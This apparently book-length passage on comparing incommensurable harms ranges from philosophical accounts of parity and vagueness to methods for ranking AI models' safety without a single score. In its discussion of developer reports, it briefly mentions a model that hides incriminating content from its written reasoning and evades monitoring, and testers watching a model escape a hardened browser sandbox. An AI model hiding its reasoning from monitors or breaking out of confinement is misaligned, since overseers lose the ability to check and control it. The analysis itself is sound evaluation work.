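1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly better-paid legal career is better than the original legal career.
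3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. Therefore the two original careers are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because any improvement to one of two equal things would make it better than the other. If two parcels weigh the same, adding a stamp to one makes it heavier. But a small rise in a lawyer's salary doesn't seem to settle the choice of career.

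So neither career is better, and they are not equal. Many philosophers concluded that such options are incomparable, but others have offered different explanations. Perhaps one career is better, or they are exactly equal, but we can't tell which. The careers could also be related in some fourth way, besides better, worse or equal, or "better" could be too vague for the question to have an answer.

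### Parity

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, may be on a par in creativity.

To show that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor because Mozart is more creative. Chang thinks that a difference as small as the one between neighbouring sculptors cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. If a small improvement to one of them also shows that Mozart and Michelangelo are not equal, and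 neither is better, some fourth relation must hold between them.

Chang's series looks like the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the series makes the same mistake, because "is comparable with" is vague. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone cannot rule out vagueness. She replies that vague cases and hard comparisons feel different once somebody settles them arbitrarily. Once a barber decides that a man with thin hair counts as bald, there is nothing left to find out, but how the two artists compare remains open even after a judge tosses a coin and declares Mozart more creative.

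### Vagueness

John Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, gives the example of a government deciding whether to preserve a rainforest or open it to business. Opening it is better if the economic benefit would be enormous, and preserving it is better if the benefit would be tiny. For some range of benefits in between, there is no clear answer. If the two policies were incomparable or on a par in that range, it would be false that either is better. Broome thinks it is neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thin hair is bald.

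Broome's original argument relied on a "collapsing principle": if it is false that Y is better than X, but not false that X is better than Y, then X is better. Canberra names its suburbs after great Australians, and Broome imagines a committee choosing between two candidates, Wye and Exe. It is false that Wye is the greater of the two, but not false that Exe is. The committee should obviously choose Exe, and from this he infers that Exe must be greater.

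Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* gives a counterexample to the collapsing principle. In Broome's retelling, Elson prefers large countries for his holidays but doesn't otherwise care about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely a better destination than Ireland, which can be true only if France is definitely large. The same comparison between France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

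Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, accepts that this refutes the principle as a general rule, but he keeps his conclusion for another reason. Jean-Paul Sartre had a student in occupied France who could stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French Forces. Suppose that on Monday the student can leave by a fairly safe route but decides to stay. On Tuesday only a dangerous route remains, and he takes it. This is definitely worse than leaving on Monday, which he could have done.

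If staying is incomparable or on a par with both ways of leaving, each decision was permissible and it is hard to say what he did wrong. If the comparisons are instead vague, then however one makes "better" precise, either leaving safely was better than staying or staying was better than leaving dangerously. One of his two decisions was therefore wrong, even if there is no fact about which.

Chang offers a different remedy in *Hard Choices* (2017). She argues that the hardest choices are between options on a par, and she thinks people can then give themselves new reasons by committing to one option. The student who commits himself to his mother on Monday has an additional reason to stay on Tuesday. A regulator could similarly adopt one weight for privacy and keep to it, instead of changing it with every decision. Broome objects that people often choose without committing to anything.

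For a safety score, parity and vagueness have similar consequences. If each defensible set of weights is one way of making "safer" precise, a model is definitely safer than another only if it scores as safer under all of them. Model A from the earlier example is therefore definitely safer than model B if every defensible weight makes a weapons answer worse than 28 insults. The ranking of models B and C reverses when a weapons answer counts as much as 514 insults. If some defensible weights are above that figure and others are below it, Broome would say that it is indeterminate which of the two is safer. A supporter of parity could say that they are on a par, which Wlodek Rabinowicz defines as its being rationally permissible to prefer either one. On both views, a published ranking of B above C would be unjustified.

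### People choose anyway

A common reply to all of these arguments is that people and institutions choose between such goods every day. Hospitals divide their budgets between hip replacements and cancer drugs, and governments decide how much to spend on road safety. These examples show that choice is possible, but not that one option was better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that a choice is justified if no alternative is better, a condition that incomparable options meet. Chang disagrees, because she thinks a justified choice needs some positive relation between the options, such as parity.

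Economists add that choices reveal rates of exchange. If a company declines to spend $3 million on a safeguard that it expects to prevent one death, it has acted as if preventing that death was worth less than $3 million. This reasoning can expose a trade-off that nobody wanted to admit. But one refusal gives only an upper limit, and the company's next decision may imply a very different one. The American life-saving programmes that Tengs and Graham studied differed so much in cost per life that no single rate could explain them. Even a consistent rate would show only what the company was willing to pay, which might be far too little.

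The third reply is that if nobody compares harms, those without a number can drop out of an official total, and the people who suffer them may have little other influence. This is a good argument for recording every harm, but it doesn't show whether the harms share a scale. Comparison can also disadvantage the weaker side, as the low weight on the Yavapai's loss did in the invented dam table.

### How people react to taboo trade-offs

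Psychologists have studied people's refusal to trade some values against others. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a fictional hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or use the money for other hospital needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a protected value against money. In another version, the administrator had one liver and two dying boys. This is a tragic trade-off, between two protected values. The researchers also varied his choice and whether he made it quickly or after long thought.

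Participants were much angrier about the choice between the boy and the money, especially if the administrator kept the money. They also judged him more harshly if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys would get a liver, taking a long time improved their opinion of him. Even considering the taboo trade was apparently an offence, which fits Raz's claim that refusing to compare has a symbolic meaning.

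People's reactions also depend on how the trade is described. In a 2003 review, Tetlock reported that many people object to a market in human organs, but that a sizeable minority of them softened when told that it was the only way to save certain lives and that the poor would be protected. This description presents the market as trading lives for lives instead of bodies for money.

The experiments measure outrage at short stories, so they can't show whether the outrage is justified. The hospital's "other needs" may well include equipment that would save other children, in which case the taboo trade was really a tragic one and the participants didn't notice. But an AI company could use the same redescription to excuse dropping a safeguard, by saying that the savings will fund more important safety work. Outsiders should believe this only if they can check how the money is spent.

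### Private conversations and one death

Suppose a company could scan the private conversations of 10 million chatbot users for signs of suicide risk. Each user loses a little privacy, and the company expects to prevent one death a year.

Much of the difficulty comes from missing data. Scanning might discourage people from telling the chatbot that they are suicidal, so some of them might not get help. If this causes more than one death a year, the company should not scan, and it doesn't need an exchange rate between privacy and life to decide that.

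Now suppose we know that scanning prevents exactly one death and mildly bothers 10 million people. Someone who is still undecided can vary the number of people bothered. If it were only ten, scanning would clearly be right. If the undecided person thinks scanning would clearly be wrong at some much larger number, such as a billion, there is a blurred zone in between, and ten million may lie inside it. Cutting the number to 9.99 million would probably not settle the matter, so the two harms are not exactly equal. Vagueness seems the most natural explanation, because the case for scanning weakens gradually as the number grows, though parity would also fit.

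Someone who thinks no amount of lost privacy could outweigh one death can still rank the two harms, because they give life absolute priority over privacy. Few societies act on that view. Any country that allows sealed letters accepts that some will help a murderer. Scanning people's messages may still be morally objectionable because they have not consented, and that objection would apply even if everyone agreed on how to weigh privacy against life.

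### Discrimination and financial loss

A hiring tool rejects 200 qualified women because they are women, and a banking chatbot gives bad advice that costs 200 customers $3,000 each. To compare these harms, investigators would first need to know how much pay each woman lost before she found another job. If each woman also lost $3,000, the comparison is fairly easy. The women lost as much money as the customers and also suffered discrimination, so their harm is worse, whatever dollar value investigators give the discrimination.

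If each customer lost $50,000, more data about wages would not settle the question, because we would still have to compare unequal treatment with a large financial loss. Reducing each customer's loss by $100 would hardly help either. Parity is more plausible here than in the scanning case, since the harms differ in kind and a reasonable person could rank them either way. But the example does not rule out Broome's account, on which the comparison is vague.

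The moral bar on trading one harm against another is much stronger for discrimination. An employer whose hiring tool turns women away may have to compensate them, but paying compensation does not entitle the employer to keep using the tool. A developer also could not defend a biased model by showing that it saves customers money. A weighted sum allows this kind of trade, because enough progress on fraud raises a model's total score even if the model still turns women away.

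The bar on offsetting does not rule out every comparison. A regulator with enough staff to investigate only one of the two cases has to decide which is more urgent, and ranking them gives neither company permission to continue. Weights that are acceptable for setting priorities may therefore still be unacceptable as a rule for what developers may offset.

### Giving one harm absolute priority

People who reject such offsets sometimes propose that no amount of a lesser harm can outweigh any amount of a graver one. The philosopher James Griffin called this "trumping". If $d$ is the expected number of deaths that a system causes and $\ell$ is the expected number of leaks, system X is safer than system Y when

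$$d_X < d_Y \quad \text{or} \quad \big(d_X = d_Y \ \text{ and } \ \ell_X < \ell_Y\big)$$

This gives a complete ranking without an exchange rate, so the harms are comparable even though no number of leaks equals a death.

The rule has a problem when probabilities are small. Suppose chatbot X has a 1-in-10-million chance of causing a death next year and will leak a million home addresses, while chatbot Y has a 2-in-10-million chance of causing a death and will leak none. The rule ranks X as safer. Because two systems almost never have exactly the same chance of causing a death, leaks would almost never affect the ranking.

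A tester who applies the rule to observed failures may not notice this, because small tests produce ties. Suppose one model helps with a weapon in 1 of every 100,000 requests and another does so in 2. If each is tested on 1,000 prompts, there is a 97 percent chance that neither will help with a weapon, and the number of privacy leaks then decides the ranking. If each is tested on 10 million prompts, the weapons answers would almost certainly decide it, so the importance of privacy would depend on the size of the test.

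If a rule ignores any chance of death below some threshold, such as 1 in a million, and treats any higher chance as overriding, its verdict can depend on whether someone assesses risks separately or as a group. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith explain in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that several risks can each fall below the threshold while their combined risk is above it. For example, if a developer releases 1,000 updates, each with a 1-in-2-million chance of killing someone, the rule ignores the risk from each update but treats their combined risk of about 1 in 2,000 as overriding.

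In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross argued that enough headaches could be worse than a death. Most people would agree that ten cases of one harm are worse than one case of a slightly graver harm. Nine such steps, from death through paralysis and broken bones down to something trivial, lead to the conclusion that a billion trivial harms are worse than one death. Anyone who gives grave harms absolute priority over trivial ones has to reject one of the steps and say that a single case of some harm outweighs any number of cases of a harm almost as bad. Norcross also pointed out that a lower speed limit would save lives, but most people accept the extra deaths for convenience.

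Griffin described a weaker rule, "discontinuity", on which enough of one value outranks any amount of another. A very large number of leaks could then outweigh a single death, but not a thousand deaths. This avoids some of the more extreme verdicts, but it leaves open how to treat risk. A 1-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is a thousand deaths in expectation, but most likely nobody would die, so it is unclear whether that chance counts as "enough" deaths.

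A very large but finite weight avoids the problem with small probabilities. If one death counts as much as 100 million leaks, chatbot X scores 10 points for its risk of death and a million for its leaks, while chatbot Y scores 20 points in total. The tester would choose Y. In most ordinary cases, a certain death would still outweigh any realistic number of leaks. But the tester would have to defend treating one death as equal to 100 million leaks.

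## Ways to report and decide without a single score

A tester who can't justify counting one death as equal to 100 million leaks can still publish useful results. Some methods need no exchange rate between harms. With others, the tester shows how much the results depend on the rate, or leaves the choice of rate to someone with more right to make it.

### Profiles

A tester makes a profile by publishing the result for each harm separately, in its own unit and with the number of prompts used to measure it. The failure counts of models A and B, before averaging, are a profile. A profile can also include information that can't be added up, such as a description of the worst failure.

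Developers publish long profiles, called system cards, with their new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes these comparisons with its predecessor, Opus 5.

| Area tested | Opus 5.5 compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Long conversations about biological weapons | Better |
| Long conversations about tracking and surveillance | Worse |
| Long conversations about influence operations | Worse |
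| Harmless answers to single requests | Slightly worse, mainly on illegal substances |
| Child safety and mental health | About the same |
| Election integrity | Slightly worse, within the margin of error |
| Even-handedness on political prompts | Slightly better |

The usual objection is that readers then weight the harms themselves without stating the weights. Someone who counts rows will think the new model is a little less safe, while someone who worries mainly about pandemics will think it is safer.

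A developer can also influence readers by choosing which result to put first. The safety summary in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) leads with the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, and refers readers to the system card for the full results. A customer who reads only the summary gives that audit nearly all the weight. Developers could reduce this effect a little by fixing the order of the rows before the test, with the most serious harms at the top.

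### Dominance

One system dominates another if it is no worse on every harm and better on at least one. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the failure rates of systems X and Y for harm $i$, X dominates Y when

$$x_i \le y_i \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad x_i < y_i \ \text{ for at least one } i$$

Using only the failure rates, the tester can rank some pairs of models but not others. A and B can't be ranked, because B does better on insults, leaks and fraud while A does better on weapons. But A dominates model C, which produced ten times as many insults, leaks and fraud answers as A and equally few weapons answers. A buyer can therefore drop C without choosing any weights, since no set of positive weights would give C a better total than A.

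The method can rank fewer pairs of models as the list of harms grows. If two models were equally good overall and chance decided which did better on each harm, one would dominate the other 12.5 percent of the time with four harms and 0.05 percent of the time with twelve. Real results are correlated across harms, so dominance is more common in practice. Still, among the four models whose Center for AI Safety dashboard scores appear earlier, none dominates another across all six tests. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57 points better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the virology test, but it does not dominate because it scored 0.3 points worse on one set of games and 2 points worse on another. A tester could ignore gaps that small, but would then have to decide how large a gap to ignore for each harm.

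Developers sometimes claim that a new model dominates an older one on a few measures. In its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, the economists' term for a gain that makes nothing else worse. Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. But the overview also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, because it is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so it does not dominate Sol on everything OpenAI tested.

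### Separate thresholds as vetoes

A regulator can set a limit for each harm and approve only systems that stay within all of them. Suppose the limits are failure rates of 5 percent for each of insults, leaks and fraud, and 0.5 percent for weapons. A passes and B fails, and B would still fail if its failure rate on insults fell to zero.

AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for how often it fails. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has two capability levels in each of three domains.

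| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training to make known weapons | Helps an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacking on a large scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
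| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI requires a model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity to have safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. At the Critical level in any domain, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model at that level. Expert testers had watched it break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. Astra also improved on its predecessor in many other ways, and received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Such gains could have hidden the cybersecurity result in an average, but they could not remove the designation under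 the framework. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and restricted access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used this better behaviour as evidence that its safeguards could contain the cyber risk. The refusals reduce the same danger that the threshold covers, so this is different from letting a good result on one harm compensate for a bad result on another.

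Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with expanded biological safeguards. The model's scores on child safety or political prompts did not affect these decisions.

### The judgements inside a threshold

Thresholds avoid exchange rates between domains, but whoever writes them still has to judge severity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines the threshold for new weapons by whether a model can replace scarce experts, of whom there might be hundreds worldwide. A footnote adds that these weapons could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model that helped experts design a new poison able to kill 500 people would fall well short of that severity.

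OpenAI defines "severe harm" as at least the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Using both thresholds reintroduces an approximate exchange rate between lives and money. At the commonly used value of $10 million per statistical life, $200 billion is equivalent to 20,000 deaths, so a purely economic disaster has to be several times as bad as a deadly one to qualify.

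Harms outside the list cannot block a release. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025 because persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict political uses through its terms of service and watch for violations. In the same revision, OpenAI removed the threshold for nuclear weapons, explaining that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting.

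Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement too. OpenAI combines test results with "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, raises concerns about where the thresholds are, especially for cybersecurity, and criticizes the framework for giving almost no detail about the tests. Thresholds on failure rates are hard to check because they require large samples. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 prompts without a failure to confirm that a model gives at most one weapons answer per 10,000 requests.

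Even arbitrary cut-offs can decide the result. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four older models on their knowledge of dangerous chemistry and their willingness to answer dangerous requests. They raised an alarm only if a model scored above 60 percent on knowledge and above 20 percent on willingness. GPT-4o exceeded both cut-offs, with 70 to 75 percent on knowledge and 50 percent on willingness. OpenAI's o1 knew as much but complied less than 15 percent of the time, so it raised no alarm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55 percent on knowledge, which counted as limited, but a knowledge cut-off of 50 percent would have put it in the same group as o1. Bowen and colleagues call their cut-offs arbitrary and use them only as an illustration.

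### Who can lift a veto

Under the framework's original version, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. Since 2025, it has been able to release models at higher levels if it considers the safeguards sufficient. It may also relax those safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to do this only if overall risk does not meaningfully rise, to announce the change, and to stay more protective than the competitor.

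Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the world may be less safe. That could well be true, but it means the veto gets weaker as competition increases.

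In both cases, the company that wants to sell the model also writes the threshold, judges the evidence and makes the final decision. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. A threshold set in law would be a firmer veto.

### Tiers

A tester can put systems into tiers when the data are too limited to rank them individually. The tester calculates a confidence interval for each system's result and groups systems whose intervals overlap. System A leaked personal data on 20 of 1,000 prompts and System B on 10. The 95 percent intervals run from 1.2 to 3.1 percent for A and from 0.5 to 1.8 percent for B, so the two share a tier. For weapons, A's interval ends below 0.4 percent and B's starts at about 0.5 percent, so they go in different tiers.

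Checking whether intervals overlap can miss statistically significant differences. With twice as many prompts and the same failure rates, A's and B's intervals for leaks would still just overlap, although a direct test of the difference would find it significant at the 1 percent level. Overlap also doesn't sort systems into neat groups. If a third model leaked on 35 of 1,000 prompts, its interval of 2.4 to 4.8 percent would overlap with A's but not B's, so A could belong in either tier. Testers often start with the best system, include every system whose interval overlaps with its interval, and begin the next tier with the first system left out. That puts A in B's tier and the third model in the next one down, even though the overlap test cannot reliably separate the third model from A.

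Tiers of this kind remove false precision, which is why the SHARP study recommends them for scores based on the worst answers. But they don't help with weights, so tiers built from a composite index keep every trade-off in it.

### Weight ranges

A tester can also publish the weights for which each ranking holds. With an insult weighted at 1, a leak at 5 and a fraud answer at 20, the break-even weights from earlier give the following rankings for models A, B and C.

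| One weapons answer counts as much as | Safest | Middle | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 28 insults | B | A | C |
| 28 to 514 insults | A | B | C |
| More than 514 insults | A | C | B |

Readers can find the row they agree with. A regulator who thinks a weapons answer is as bad as 1,000 insults and one who thinks it is as bad as a million are in the same row, and both would rank A first and B last.

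To compare two models, the tester doesn't even need weights for leaks and fraud. The tester can instead ask a question that most people could answer without knowing what a weight is. B gives ten more weapons answers than A, but 30 fewer insults, 10 fewer leaks and 10 fewer fraud answers. If harms simply add up, A is therefore safer whenever one weapons answer is worse than three insults, one leak and one fraud answer together.

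The statement is much harder to read with twelve harms and several disputed weights, because the ranges become regions in many dimensions. It also depends on the failure counts being right. And a reader who has no idea how bad a weapons answer is won't learn that from a range.

### Asking affected people and experts to set the trade-offs

In multi-criteria analysis, a group agrees on the criteria, has specialists score the options on each one, and then discusses the weights. Each weight usually reflects how much a specific change, called a swing, matters. For example, participants judge whether reducing answers about weapons from ten to none matters more than reducing insults from 40 to 10, rather than whether weapons matter more than insults in general. This prevents them from giving a subject a high weight just because it sounds important.

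The UK used the method to decide what to do with its most hazardous nuclear waste. In 2003, the government appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, which narrowed a long list of options, including firing the waste into space, to forms of long-term storage and burial. Specialists scored the remaining options on criteria such as public safety, security, cost and the burden on later generations. The committee asked citizens' panels, schoolchildren and people who lived near nuclear sites what mattered to them. Its members then weighted the criteria with these views in mind, and tried other weights to see if the ranking of the options changed.

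Deep burial ranked above storage. The members also discussed the options separately, without adding up scores, and again preferred burial. In July 2006 they recommended deep burial, but only in a community willing to host the site, with safe storage until the site was ready. The government accepted their advice in October.

Two of the committee's scientists had left in 2005, and both criticised it for making too little use of scientific expertise. Agreement on the method also didn't produce a site. People may accept a trade-off for the country as a whole but reject it for their own area. In January 2013, Cumbria County Council voted to stop taking part in the search, although two district councils in the area wanted to continue.

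Multi-criteria analysis generally produces a total for each option, so it still needs weights and mainly changes who sets them. The nuclear committee's separate discussion protected it from following a total its members could not defend. For AI, a panel might include fraud investigators, weapons specialists and people whom stalkers had traced through leaked addresses. Choosing the participants would be contentious, because a panel with more fraud victims may give fraud more weight. The method is also slow. The nuclear committee took more than two and a half years, and a chatbot may be obsolete within one. It therefore makes more sense for a panel to set thresholds or weight ranges that testers can reuse than to judge each model.

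### Choosing a method for the decision

Thresholds suit the decision to release a model, because the developer is judging a single system and needs a yes-or-no answer. It doesn't matter whether the model is safer than a competitor's if it can help a novice make a nerve agent. Dominance over the previous version, meaning the new model is no worse on any harm and better on at least one, is poor evidence here because the previous version may have been unacceptable too.

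A buyer choosing among several systems can drop the dominated ones without losing anything, and the buyer's own limits may rule out a few more. A profile is enough to choose among the rest if one is clearly better on what the buyer cares about. If none is, weight ranges help. The returns desk that preferred B could check whether, for its customers, it would really accept ten more weapons answers in exchange for 30 fewer insults, 10 fewer leaks and 10 fewer fraud answers.

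Regulators have to treat companies alike and explain their decisions to the people who lose out. This favours thresholds, preferably ones set through public deliberation. Profiles leave an official too much room to weight the harms differently for each company, and a regulator who relied on dominance could rarely decide anything.

Thresholds are too coarse for tracking safety over time. Two successive models can both be rated Critical in cybersecurity even if the second is far more dangerous. Developers also change their thresholds, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it revised its definition for new weapons. A profile based on the same tests each year is more informative, but with twelve harms moving in different directions, it may not show clearly whether safety is improving overall.

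A composite index does that job better, as long as its builder keeps the tests and weights fixed. It also gives a complete ranking, which helps a regulator that oversees 200 chatbots but needs to choose the ten it has enough staff to inspect. Because the publisher sets the formula in advance, a developer can't pick its best result for the launch page. These advantages are greatest when the harms are frequent, limited in size and fairly similar.

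A tester can keep those advantages and still use a veto for the gravest harms. The 0.5 percent limit on weapons answers excludes B, however many polite answers it gives. The tester then ranks A and C by their average failure rate on insults, leaks and fraud, which is 2.7 percent for A and 26.7 percent for C.
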